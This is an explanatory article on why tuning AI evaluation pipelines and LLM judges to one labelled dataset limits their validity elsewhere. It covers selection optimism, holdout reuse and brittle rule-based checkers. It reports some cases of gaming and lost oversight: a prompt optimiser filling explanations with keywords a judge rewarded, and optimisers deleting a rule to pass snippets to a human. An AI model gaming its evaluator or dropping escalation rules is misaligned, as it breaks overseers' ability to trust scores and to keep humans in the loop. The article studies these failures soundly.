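# Why tuning an evaluation pipeline to one dataset can limit its validity elsewhere

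## What a hybrid evaluation pipeline is and what makes its scores valid

A hybrid evaluation pipeline scores the outputs of AI systems by combining at least two kinds of evaluator. An evaluator is any component, or the whole pipeline, that assigns a score or verdict to an output. The usual components are fixed rules, such as string matches and unit tests; judges, which are language models prompted or fine-tuned to evaluate outputs; and trained metrics, which are models that learn from human ratings to produce a numeric quality score. Designers check the pipeline and its components against human labels.

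Designers combine these methods because each is weak alone. BestHub's *Decoding Anthropic’s Agent Evaluation Methodology*, a summary of a guide by the AI company Anthropic, describes the trade-offs. Code-based checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they fail when a legitimate answer takes an unexpected form. Judges can handle nuance but vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human review is the gold standard but is slow and expensive. Exact comparison with a reference has a deeper problem because, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Assurance*, a language model can give many valid responses to one input, so there is no single expected output to compare against.

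Designers usually adjust a pipeline until its scores agree with human labels on some dataset. This is sensible, since an unadjusted pipeline is often poor. But some of the adjustments may fit peculiarities of that dataset, and the scores may then no longer agree with human labels on other tasks or systems.

### One answer, from phone to score

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) tests AI agents that operate an emulated Android phone for a user whose habits and tastes the agent has to infer or ask about. In one of its 192 tasks, the user is Lucas, a 19-year-old computer science student who writes in slang and dislikes formality. The agent is told to ask his mother for money because he is running short this month. Suppose the agent sends her a text message.

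Software first turns what happened on the phone into a short structured record of the type of action, the recipient, the number and the body of the message. It also adds the user's stored preferences about tone. In the shopping and food-delivery apps, hooks in the code send the details of each order for the same purpose. The later stages have no access to anything the record omits.

Fixed rules then check facts that a program can verify. In KnowU-Bench, these include whether the recipient is right, whether an order or calendar event exists, whether an action happened within its time window, and whether the agent continued after the user refused. For fully programmatic tasks, the result is 0 or 1. In some personalised tasks, the same checks give a partial base score.

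Next, the judge receives a prompt containing Lucas's profile, the request, the record and a rubric of five points: the message should be casual and full of slang, include playful emoji, avoid formality, involve no phone call, and feel endearing. A scoring guide assigns 1.0 to a perfect match, 0.5 to a message noticeably off in tone, and 0.0 to a formal message or a call. The judge writes its reasoning and then a number between two tags, and software has to extract that number. KnowU-Bench has no trained metric, but a pipeline with one could run it at this point.

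The pipeline combines the two results with a weight λ that differs from task to task:

S = λ · S_rule + (1 − λ) · S_judge

Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 for deterministic tasks and 0 for purely semantic ones. For tasks in between, the judge's score gets more weight when more of the requirements depend on the user's preferences. For example, if λ were 0.4, a message that reaches the right person (rule score 1) in a slightly stiff tone (judge score 0.5) would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

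An agent succeeds at a task only if S exceeds 0.99, so the message to Lucas's mother fails. Applying this threshold instead of averaging the scores can reverse the ranking of two models. On the harder personalised tasks, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has a slightly higher average score than Seed 2.0 Pro (0.60 against 0.57) but a much lower success rate (9.5% against 27.9%).

Finally, Chen and colleagues compared two automatic scores with the mean ratings four human experts gave to 26 recorded runs. The hybrid score was closer to the experts' ratings than a score from rules alone. This is reasonable evidence for including a judge, but weak evidence for any particular λ, because 26 runs is few for a benchmark of this size and a rules-only score is easy to beat wherever the experts cared about tone.

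### What designers can tune

Chen and colleagues derived λ from the make-up of each task, but many designers instead fit their settings to labels. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a tutorial from Google's Chrome for Developers, describes the usual procedure. The designer collects 30 to 50 outputs with human labels and runs the judge on them. The designer then reads the judge's stated reasons wherever it disagrees with the humans, edits the prompt, and repeats the process until agreement reaches a target such as 85%. Those examples form the tuning set, and labelled examples from the same source that were not used in this process form a held-out set.

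Nearly every stage offers something to adjust:

- In parsing, designers choose how to extract the answer, how much evidence to pass on, and what to do when a call to the judge fails. Chrome for Developers' *Build your evaluation pipeline* recommends recording an error after several retries, because counting a broken call as a failed output skews the results.
- Fixed rules have match patterns, text clean-up steps, numeric tolerances and time windows.
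- For a judge, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* lists the choice between fine-tuning and prompting, the underlying model, a binary or numeric scale, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. There is also the wording of the rubric, and the few-shot examples, which are labelled samples placed in the prompt. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for rubric-based judging, adds panels of several judges and rubrics that mix yes-or-no criteria with graded ones.
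- A trained metric depends on its base model and above all on the human ratings in its training data.
- Combination involves weights, pass thresholds and the form of the rule itself: a weighted sum, a requirement that every check pass, or some mixture. Weights that suit one generation of systems can also go stale.

The human labels are a design choice too. Someone decides who labels, how many people label each item, and how to merge their votes. Changing any of these changes the labels that all the other settings are tuned to match.

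### Measuring agreement

Testing an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels goes by the name of meta-evaluation. Several measures recur.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of items on which the evaluator's verdict equals the human label | 17 matching verdicts out of 20 give 85% |
| Exact match | Share of outputs whose text is identical to the reference answer | Against the reference "12", the output "12.0" counts as wrong |
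| Mean absolute error | Average distance between the evaluator's score and the human score, ignoring sign | Scores of 0.7 and 0.4 against human scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.15 |
| True-positive rate, or recall | Of the items humans put in the positive class, the share the evaluator also puts there | Flagging 8 of 10 bad outputs gives 80% |
| True-negative rate | Of the items humans put in the negative class, the share the evaluator also puts there | Passing 81 of 90 good outputs gives 90% |
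| Kendall's τ | Pairs of systems in the same order as the reference ranking, minus pairs in the opposite order, divided by all pairs | Four systems make six pairs, and one reversed pair gives (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67 |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* gives the standard example of a judge that always answers "pass". If 90% of outputs are good, this judge is 90% accurate but catches no failures. With "fail" as the positive class, its true-positive rate is 0% and its true-negative rate is 100%. Other work treats a correct answer as the positive class, which swaps the two rates, so readers have to check the convention before comparing numbers. The always-pass judge has a Cohen's kappa of 0, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

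Tuning can also improve one measure while barely changing another or making it worse. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' ratings of 7,083 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with those of the human reviewers. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the study tested ten prompts. Guidance written for the conference's area chairs, which included choosing the lower rating when undecided, cut the mean absolute error from 1.577 to 0.942 points, but the rank correlation with the human ratings (1 would mean an identical ordering) rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. Another prompt supplied historical score patterns and told the model to lower its first rating, usually by about a point. This brought the model's average rating to within 0.052 points of the human average, but the rank correlation was only 0.321. The model had become less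 generous without becoming much better at telling good papers from bad ones. A designer who watched only the average would have picked the second of these prompts, even though its ordering of the papers matched the reviewers' less closely.

Rankings are sometimes more stable than scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, ranked 12 systems under several judges. Stricter judges lowered the scores, but the order of the systems stayed the same. A claim that one system beats another could therefore still hold under a stricter judge, even if a claim about its pass rate would not.

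### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

Educational and psychological testing has dealt with this problem for decades. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is "not a property of the test" but of what the scores mean and the actions people take on them. On this view, whether that meaning holds across groups and settings is always an empirical question. A claim that a pipeline is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the pipeline measures, for which outputs, and for what decision.

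Messick names two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment leaves out part of what it should measure, as would happen if KnowU-Bench checked only the recipient of the message. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on something the assessment should not measure, such as the length of an answer or a format that the parser cannot read. Both are easy to miss with a single dataset. For example, a rule that depends on the layout of the output appears to work perfectly if every output in the tuning set has the same layout.

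The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure in which one states the inference, lists the conditions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this procedure to machine learning and writes it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. The paper covers benchmarks for predictive models, but the procedure transfers easily to evaluators because an evaluator is itself a model that predicts human labels.

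Suppose a judge agrees with humans on 85% of a labelled set. To infer that it will do about as well on new items from the same source, we need labelled items that are independent of the judge, drawn at random from that source, and numerous enough. Tuning the judge on those items breaks the independence. Inferring that it will do as well on another task, or on outputs from another system, also requires evidence that agreement holds up across such changes, which more items from the original source cannot provide.

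Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous image-classification benchmark, by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking stayed intact. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle distribution shift, a difference between the data used for validation and the data encountered in later use. Freiesleben and Zezulka respond with a narrower claim, that ImageNet supports statements about which models are better, but much less about how often they will be right elsewhere.

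Not everyone accepts this account of validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts it with the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, which requires the attribute being measured to produce the scores. One complaint against Messick's account is that it becomes extremely broad, mixing measurement with the ethics of using the results. The dispute matters less to evaluators than it might seem, because a judge's scores could track the quality of answers on one dataset and their formatting on another, and both accounts would count that as a failure.

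How much evidence is enough depends on the intended use. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, makes this point about assessment in general. The Chrome tutorial uses the example of an app that writes advertising mottos. A toxicity check for the app should catch every toxic motto even if it wrongly flags some harmless ones, while a brand-fit check needs to balance missed problems against false alarms. A judge with one fixed pair of error rates could therefore be suitable for checking brand fit but not toxicity.

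The evidence also depends on which people provide the labels. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, had three judges and three human annotators score legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other far more than the humans did (agreement coefficients of 0.41 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect). Yet each judge correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average human score. Consistency among judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The correlations may be weak partly because three annotators who barely agree produce a noisy average, which no judge could track closely. Merged labels can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that where human raters disagree, comparing judges with the pooled human label often makes them appear to match or surpass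 humans.

An evaluator's scope of validity is the set of tasks, systems, label standards and uses for which there is evidence that its scores are valid. Some developers document this scope alongside the metric. The human evidence for KnowU-Bench's hybrid score comes from four experts and 26 runs on one benchmark.

### Specificity, robustness and the price of fit

Specificity here means how closely an evaluator fits one dataset. The word also has a statistical meaning, the true-negative rate, and AX Foundry's *CaliberHQ*, a tool for aligning judges with human labels, lists it in that sense beside precision and recall. The statistical measure is always called the true-negative rate here. A judge tuned hard to one dataset may have a high or low true-negative rate. Robustness is how well an evaluator keeps its agreement with human labels when tasks, systems or output styles change.

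A drop in agreement on new data does not establish that specificity and robustness pull against each other. Suppose a judge agrees with humans on 80% of dataset A and 75% of dataset B. After tuning on part of A, it reaches 90% on the tuning set, 86% on held-out items from A, and 78% on B. The four-point drop from the tuning set to the held-out set is selection optimism, the part of the score that came from choosing settings on those examples. The eight-point drop from held-out A to B is the transfer gap. Despite this gap, tuning improved the judge on B, from 75% to 78%. If agreement on B had instead fallen to 70%, tuning would have improved the judge on A but made it worse on B.

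Fitting an evaluator more closely to one dataset can make it more accurate there but less accurate elsewhere. Identifying when this happens requires comparing the tuned evaluator with its untuned version or with a less closely fitted alternative.

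## What tuning on a small labelled set adds to the score

When a tuned evaluator does worse on data from a different source, the total drop is selection optimism plus the transfer gap. A held-out set from the same source measures only the selection optimism, because its items come from the same tasks and systems as the tuning items and were labelled by the same people. If those annotators favoured long answers, and tuning produced a judge that does too, the judge will also do well on the held-out set. The designer will discover the problem only with labels from people who don't share that preference. A small drop between the tuning set and the held-out set therefore suggests that tuning fitted little of the noise in individual items, but it isn't evidence that the evaluator will work on other data.

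### The best of twenty equally poor prompts

Selection optimism does not require anyone to do anything foolish. Suppose a designer writes 20 judge prompts for a pass-or-fail task, and every one of them truly agrees with humans 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin. The designer tries all 20 on the same number of labelled items and keeps the best. If the prompts' errors are independent, the expected score of the winner is

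E[best] = (1/n) · Σ (1 − F(t)^k), summed over t = 0, 1, …, n − 1

where n is the number of items, k the number of prompts, and F(t) the probability that a single prompt matches at most t labels. The term F(t)^k is the chance that all k prompts score t or lower. A simpler approximation is

E[best] ≈ p + z_k · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true agreement and z_k is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for k = 20.

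If 20 prompts are all truly 50% accurate, the best one should score about 74% on 15 items and about 54% on 500 items, and all of the apparent improvement is luck. The number of items matters more here than the number of prompts. On 15 items, trying 100 prompts instead of 20 raises the best prompt's expected score from 74% to only 81%.

The same arithmetic applies to judges that are quite good. Suppose a designer follows the Chrome tutorial with 40 labelled outputs and a target of 85%, and the judge's true agreement is 80%. A single prompt reaches the target by chance 29% of the time. With five independent prompts of the same quality, the chance that at least one reaches it is 81%. The designer then stops and reports success.

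Real prompts are not independent, and this helps. Designers score them on the same items, usually with the same underlying model, and most rewordings get the same items right and the same items wrong. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the approximation gains a factor of √(1 − ρ):

E[best] ≈ p + z_k · √(1 − ρ) · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With ρ = 0.8, the winner on 15 items should show about 61% instead of 74%. The prompts may also differ in true quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. The 74% figure is best read as a warning about how high a score chance alone can produce on 15 items, not as a forecast for any particular project.

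Some evidence suggests that tuning inflates scores less in practice because the candidates' errors are correlated. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle computed the public leaderboard from 3,600 hidden labels and the final ranking from another 8,400. The leading entries did very slightly better on the second set, by an amount that random splits of the data could explain, whereas overfitting to the public labels should have made them do worse. The top 50 scores rose and fell together across splits, which Blum and Hardt attribute to related classifiers failing on roughly the same items. But most people tuning a judge have far fewer than 3,600 labels.

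### How a held-out set wears out

The obvious remedy is to score the winning version once on labelled items that played no part in choosing it. That score is unbiased, although on 15 items it is also very noisy. If the designer dislikes the result, edits the prompt and scores it again on the same items, the second score is less reliable. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why. The usual guarantee for a held-out estimate assumes that the version being tested is independent of the held-out data, which is no longer true once an earlier held-out score has influenced that version.

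Their demonstration uses data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier can beat 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then let the 500 strongest vote on the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the overfitting, which showed up only on fresh data.

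How much the designer learns from each look at the data matters, as well as the number of looks. Dwork and colleagues show that if everything an analyst has learned from a dataset fits into k bits, the chance that the next result is misleading grows by a factor of at most 2^k. An answer of "better" or "not better" reveals one bit. Reading every item on which the judge and the humans disagree reveals the items themselves, and their wording can end up in the next prompt. This is sensible for a tuning set, and tutorials recommend it, but a held-out set read this way becomes part of the tuning set.

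In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a prompt optimiser of the same name. It uses one model to criticise a prompt and another to rewrite sections of it, then keeps the versions that score best on a fixed validation split. On SST-5, a task of sorting film-review snippets into five levels of sentiment, the search raised accuracy on its 300 validation examples from 54.0% to 59.9%, but accuracy on a separate test set only went from 56.2% to 56.3%. The optimiser used only the scores on the validation examples, not their text. The prompt was for doing a task rather than judging one, but the selection step is the same in both cases.

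The paper also uses statistical theory to calculate margins of error for a search of this kind with 500 validation examples. The 95% margin is 6.1 points for one prompt chosen in advance and 10.3 points for about 1,000 prompts all chosen in advance. When earlier scores influence which prompts come next, the margin that Acharya and colleagues can prove exceeds 24 points, which is too wide to be useful. The 10.3-point margin does not apply to such a search, even if it evaluated only 1,000 prompts, because the validation scores helped decide which prompts were evaluated.

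Two proposals aim to make a held-out set last longer. Both put a program between the designer and the labels.

- Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, compares a candidate's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it simply repeats the training score, so the designer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it releases the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the coin-flip experiment this prevented the overfitting.
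- The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. One version sets the margin automatically, from the variation in the item-by-item differences between the two candidates.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack. The attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score more than half correct, and takes a majority vote among them. Each list kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack makes the gap between the reported and true scores grow in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels. For k candidates fixed in advance, the error grows only as √(log k / n). The Ladder's guaranteed error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which increases very little with extra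 submissions.

These guarantees are for large sets. With 20 prompts and 50 labels, the Ladder's expression comes to about 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, before any constants. Thresholdout does no better. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives a confidence bound for it. At 95% confidence, with the coin-flip experiment's threshold of 0.04, the threshold alone contributes about 18 points to that bound. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels the Ladder needs rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Several engineers who tune against one label set and share their results are much like one participant with several accounts, so they would need more labels too.

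The habit behind the Ladder, accepting a new version only when it clearly beats the old one, is still worth having with 50 labels. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who use held-out data only for this check are already roughly following the algorithm, which may be why reusing the data often does less harm than the theory allows. When tuning a judge, this means ignoring a one-item improvement.

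### A judge that scored 80% on its tuning set

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on several months of running automatic prompt optimisation in production, mostly for reviewing contracts. One of the ten test suites covered code quality. In it, a judge rated software repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The calibration loop ran the judge on labelled repositories, compared its ratings with the reference scores, analysed the mismatches, changed the prompt and repeated.

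Tuned on a subset of 15 repositories, the judge reached 80% exact agreement with the labels. On the full suite of 54, the same prompt reached 51.9%. The full suite appears to include the subset, which makes the real drop larger than it looks. If the judge matched 12 of the 15 and 28 of all 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or about 41%. (Elsewhere the paper calls the subset ten cases. On that reading the remainder is 20 of 44, or about 45%, and the conclusion hardly changes.)

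It is hard to say how much of the drop from 80% to 41% is selection optimism, because the labels changed along with the items. Senior engineers scored the 15 repositories and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and used that model to label the other 39. The 80% therefore measures agreement with the engineers, while the 41% measures agreement with the model. The 0.3 was measured on the same 15 repositories used to tune the model, which may well be less accurate on the other 39. Wahi discloses this and calls it an example of the problem the paper describes.

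Chance alone could explain much of the difference. If the judge's true agreement were 52%, the best of 20 independent prompts on 15 items would show about 76% agreement on average. If it were 41%, the best would show about 65% on average, and reaching 80% would take many more attempts or using the mismatches to revise the prompts. Picking the best prompt probably inflated the score substantially, and the change of labels probably caused some loss, but nobody can recover the share due to each. Engineers' scores for even 20 of the remaining repositories would have made it much easier to separate the two effects.

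Wahi also describes six rounds of trying to improve the judge on the full suite. The third column below converts the percentages back to repository counts.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Exact match | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions, to curb leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
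| 4 | Step-by-step verification before scoring | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Written rationale placed before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric edits gained nothing. The caps added in rounds 3 and 5 correspond to two mistakes that Wahi describes elsewhere. In one, the judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a backend service that never released its memory, where the human expert gave it 1. In the other, the judge gave an overall 4 to an interface component that never closed its subscriptions, where the expert gave it 2. Each cap looks like a sensible response to a particular error, but neither raised exact agreement across the suite above the baseline.

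Round 6 kept the rubric's wording but had the judge write its rationale before its score. A language model writes one token at a time, so a judge that gives its score first then writes reasons for a number it has already chosen. Putting the rationale first gained 9.3 points over round 5. Wahi concludes that structural constraints work where advice in a prompt does not.

That may be right, but the table is weak evidence for it. The gain is five repositories over round 5, which was the worst round, and three repositories (5.6 points) over the baseline. Even if no repository moved the wrong way, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06 for the first gain and p = 0.25 for the second. Wahi ran each version once, on one model family, and most of the labels came from the calibrated model. The better argument for the change is that it has a plausible mechanism and almost no capacity to overfit.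 The order of two fields is a single yes-or-no choice, so it can't store facts about 54 repositories the way a page of special cases could.

Elsewhere, the paper reports held-out results for prompts that carry out tasks instead of judging them. Wahi's optimiser fixes the split between training and held-out cases at the start of a run, and the models that propose edits have no access to the held-out cases or the reasons any of them failed. Most suites have only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points, and Wahi uses no held-out set for suites of under 20 cases. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as the one result in the paper that can support a claim of generalisation. The gains amount to nine more training cases and two more held-out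 cases passed, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence.

Those 19 cases also could not show whether an edit improved the output or merely exploited the scoring, because a language-model judge graded both parts of the split and such an edit would have raised scores on both. Wahi saw this happen in another suite, where an optimiser filled its explanations with keywords that the judge scored highly. Other failures reported in the paper, in parsing and in text-overlap scoring, would also have affected both training and held-out cases.

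### Learning a standard or learning a dataset

A judge prompt can contain many specific rules without being overfitted. Some of the rules that Wahi's optimiser added for contract review contained exact numbers that a practitioner would recognise as policy, and banning them would have made the prompt worse. Wahi's test is to ask whether a rule would still be correct if every case in the evaluation set were replaced. A limit on contract length passes if it came from a published standard, but fails if it was inferred from three failing cases that happened to exceed it. An automatic check of the text can't tell these two rules apart, because they can have identical wording and differ only in where they came from.

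Acharya and colleagues used SPLICE to optimise a judge's rubric on HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated assistants' responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They sought to maximise the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones, averaged over the five criteria. Across six judge models, the average correlation was 0.555 with the original hand-written rubric and 0.674 with the best search strategy.

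Some of the search's additions read like a standard. The optimised rubric treats complexity and verbosity as descriptions, so a simple answer does not lose overall marks for being simple. That rule should hold wherever people use those terms the same way. Other additions are more suspicious. The rubric contains "default high" clauses, and the judge must give a 4 rather than a 3 unless it can name a specific claim that is clearly wrong and central to the answer.

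That rule may reflect the standard HelpSteer2's annotators used, if they reserved low marks for serious and identifiable errors. It may instead have improved agreement because most responses in the dataset received high marks and the rule favours them. The second explanation is an inference, since Acharya and colleagues describe the clauses as a guard against systematic under-scoring and do not claim that the rubric came to reflect the dataset's score distribution. The choice of measure is some evidence against it, because adding a point to every rating would not change the rank correlation. The rule must have changed the order or the ties, for instance by giving the same score to responses that the original rubric separated and the annotators did not.

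Even so, the rule could do harm on other data. Suppose a judge identifies the flaw in 60% of seriously flawed responses and gives the other 40% the default score of 4. If 10% of all responses are seriously flawed, it over-scores 4% of them all. If half are seriously flawed, as might happen with a weaker assistant or harder questions, the same judge applying the same standard over-scores 20%.

The reported gain cannot show which of the two readings is right. It was measured on the same 400 validation examples that the search used to choose the rubric, so that selection inflates it by an unknown amount. A gain of 0.119 is large for a sample of that size, and some of it is probably real. A fresh sample from HelpSteer2 would show how much, but the rubric should do well there under either reading. Distinguishing the readings requires responses with a different share of bad answers, rated by people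 applying the same instructions.

Tuning can also remove instructions from a prompt. In a separate experiment, Acharya and colleagues added a rule to the SST-5 prompt telling the model to pass any snippet that mentions "film" or "movie" to a human instead of classifying it. The rule applied to about 26% of snippets, and following it did not count towards the accuracy score. When the search was free to edit the rule, 73% to 98% of the candidate prompts reworded or deleted it, depending on the set-up. The model had followed the rule on 96.5% of the test snippets that triggered it before optimisation, but did so on at most 1.4% afterwards. With the rule's text locked, the figure fell only to 66.8%, because edits to the surrounding sections still weakened the rule's effect.

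A judge's rubric can suffer the same kind of loss. If the tuning labels overlook a rare but serious failure, a clause about that failure lowers the judge's agreement with the labels, and an optimiser can raise agreement by dropping it. Wahi saw something similar in production with an agent that reviewed contracts. A data-loading fault marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match. The deletion would have looked like an improvement on held-out contracts affected by the same fault.

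## How fixed rules come to depend on one dataset's format

Designers write fixed rules while looking at particular outputs and reference answers, and revise a rule when it gets one of them wrong. This fits the rule to those examples, even though it has less to tune, with no prompt and often only one numerical setting. For most tasks a program can't check correctness directly, so it checks something easier to compute. The result agrees with correctness only while outputs keep the form the designer had in mind.

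| Rule | What the program checks | A correct output it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer and the reference are the same string | "0.75" when the reference is "3/4" |
| Regular expression | Whether the text fits a written pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by digits | "Answer: twelve" |
| Answer extraction | Whether a parser can find a final answer to pass to the next rule | An answer in the closing sentence, when the parser looks for a box |
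| Overlap threshold | Whether the output shares enough words with a reference passage | A short quotation of the one sentence that matters |
| State check | Whether a file, page or database has the expected contents at the end | A correct file saved under another sensible name |

### A correct quotation that fails

In several of the contract-review suites that Wahi ran, an agent had to quote the part of a clause that broke a policy. The scoring program compared the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the agent's quotation A with those in the passage B that a human reviewer had flagged:

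J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap, J, is the number of tokens the two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. A quotation passed if J was at least 0.50.

Suppose the reviewer flagged 40 distinct tokens and the agent quotes 15 of them, leaving out the boilerplate. The passages share 15 tokens and contain 40 between them, so the overlap is 15/40 = 0.375 and the quotation fails. To pass, the agent would have to quote at least 20 tokens, whether or not the extra five matter. Wahi found that agents often quoted only the operative sentence or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis, as human reviewers also do, and lost marks for answers that people considered correct.

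The result also depends on how much text the reviewer highlighted. If another reviewer had flagged only 25 tokens around the same sentence, the same quotation would score 15/25 = 0.60 and pass. A threshold that suits reviewers who highlight phrases will be too strict for reviewers who highlight whole clauses. Lowering it to 0.35 would let this quotation pass, but also any other 15 tokens from the span, even if they were all boilerplate. A quotation that omits only the word "not" would also pass, with a score of 39/40 = 0.975.

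### When the parser sets the score

Wahi also describes two incidents in which the code around the evaluator determined the result. In the first, an optimiser was rewriting the prompt for the judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then produced loose prose with none of the expected rating fields. The parser caught the errors and silently entered a 3 for every missing rating. The mean absolute error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection step promoted the prompt with no rubric, and only a human audit caught the problem.

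A constant score can have a lower average error than a real judge when the reference scores are close to that constant. If people rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 3 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.0. Giving every repository a 3 has an average error of 0.5, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. On a dataset where people mostly gave 5s, the same fallback would have raised the error, and the selection step would probably have rejected the prompt. The fallback also looks harmless when parsing rarely fails, because one missing rating in a hundred hardly affects the average, but it replaces the judge entirely when every rating is missing.

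In the second incident, an edit to an agent's prompt changed the requested output from a single JSON object, which has named fields, to a list of findings. The agent returned a valid JSON list with correct classifications, but the scoring script crashed when it tried to look up a named field in the list. Such a crash either stops the whole run or, if the surrounding code catches the error, gives a pass rate of 0%, which leads the optimiser to discard a sound edit.

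Wahi's later system applies each edit provisionally and rejects it if the prompt no longer parses or its declared output format has changed. This prevents the crash by forbidding the new format. The scorer still depends on the old format, but that requirement is now written down and enforced by a program.

### Mathematical answers

Mathematics should suit fixed rules well, since answers are short and usually right or wrong. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on it. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical datasets, collected answers from four open models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, including some for a fifth dataset of general science questions, and agreed with them closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

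The table gives the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that each checker rejected. All the answers come from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct at least 98% of the time. Almost all the errors were correct answers that the checker rejected, and how often this happened varied widely by dataset. Someone who validated the Hugging Face checker only on Math would find that it misses one correct answer in twenty, but the same code misses more than half on the science questions, where answers are more varied and less structured.

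The Hugging Face checker also did worse on stronger models. It rejected an average of 8% of correct answers from the two DeepSeek reasoning models, more than from the weaker Qwen models in the study. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers take forms the rules can't match. One reference answer was the binomial coefficient for choosing four items from n, and the checker rejected the same quantity written as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

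If a checker wrongly rejects a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, the models look closer in ability than they are. Suppose a weaker model answers 60% of questions correctly and the checker rejects 2% of those correct answers, while a stronger model answers 80% correctly and the checker rejects 12%. Their measured scores are 58.8% and 70.4%, so the stronger model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 11.6.

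Much of the rejection comes from trivial formatting. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error, and no labeling is needed. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of the four, both settings of the Math-Verify library, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In that library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures.

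These percentages don't measure how many marks a real system would lose, because real systems don't produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions. But if no output in the tuning set ends with a full stop, people tuning the checker on that set won't find out how it handles one.

Xin found a wrong acceptance that depends even more directly on the dataset. One configuration treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. Given answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all the others. The overall false-acceptance rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of test items with correct answers of 10,000 or more (206 of 1,287). The same test would give 0% on a set of primary-school problems with small answers.

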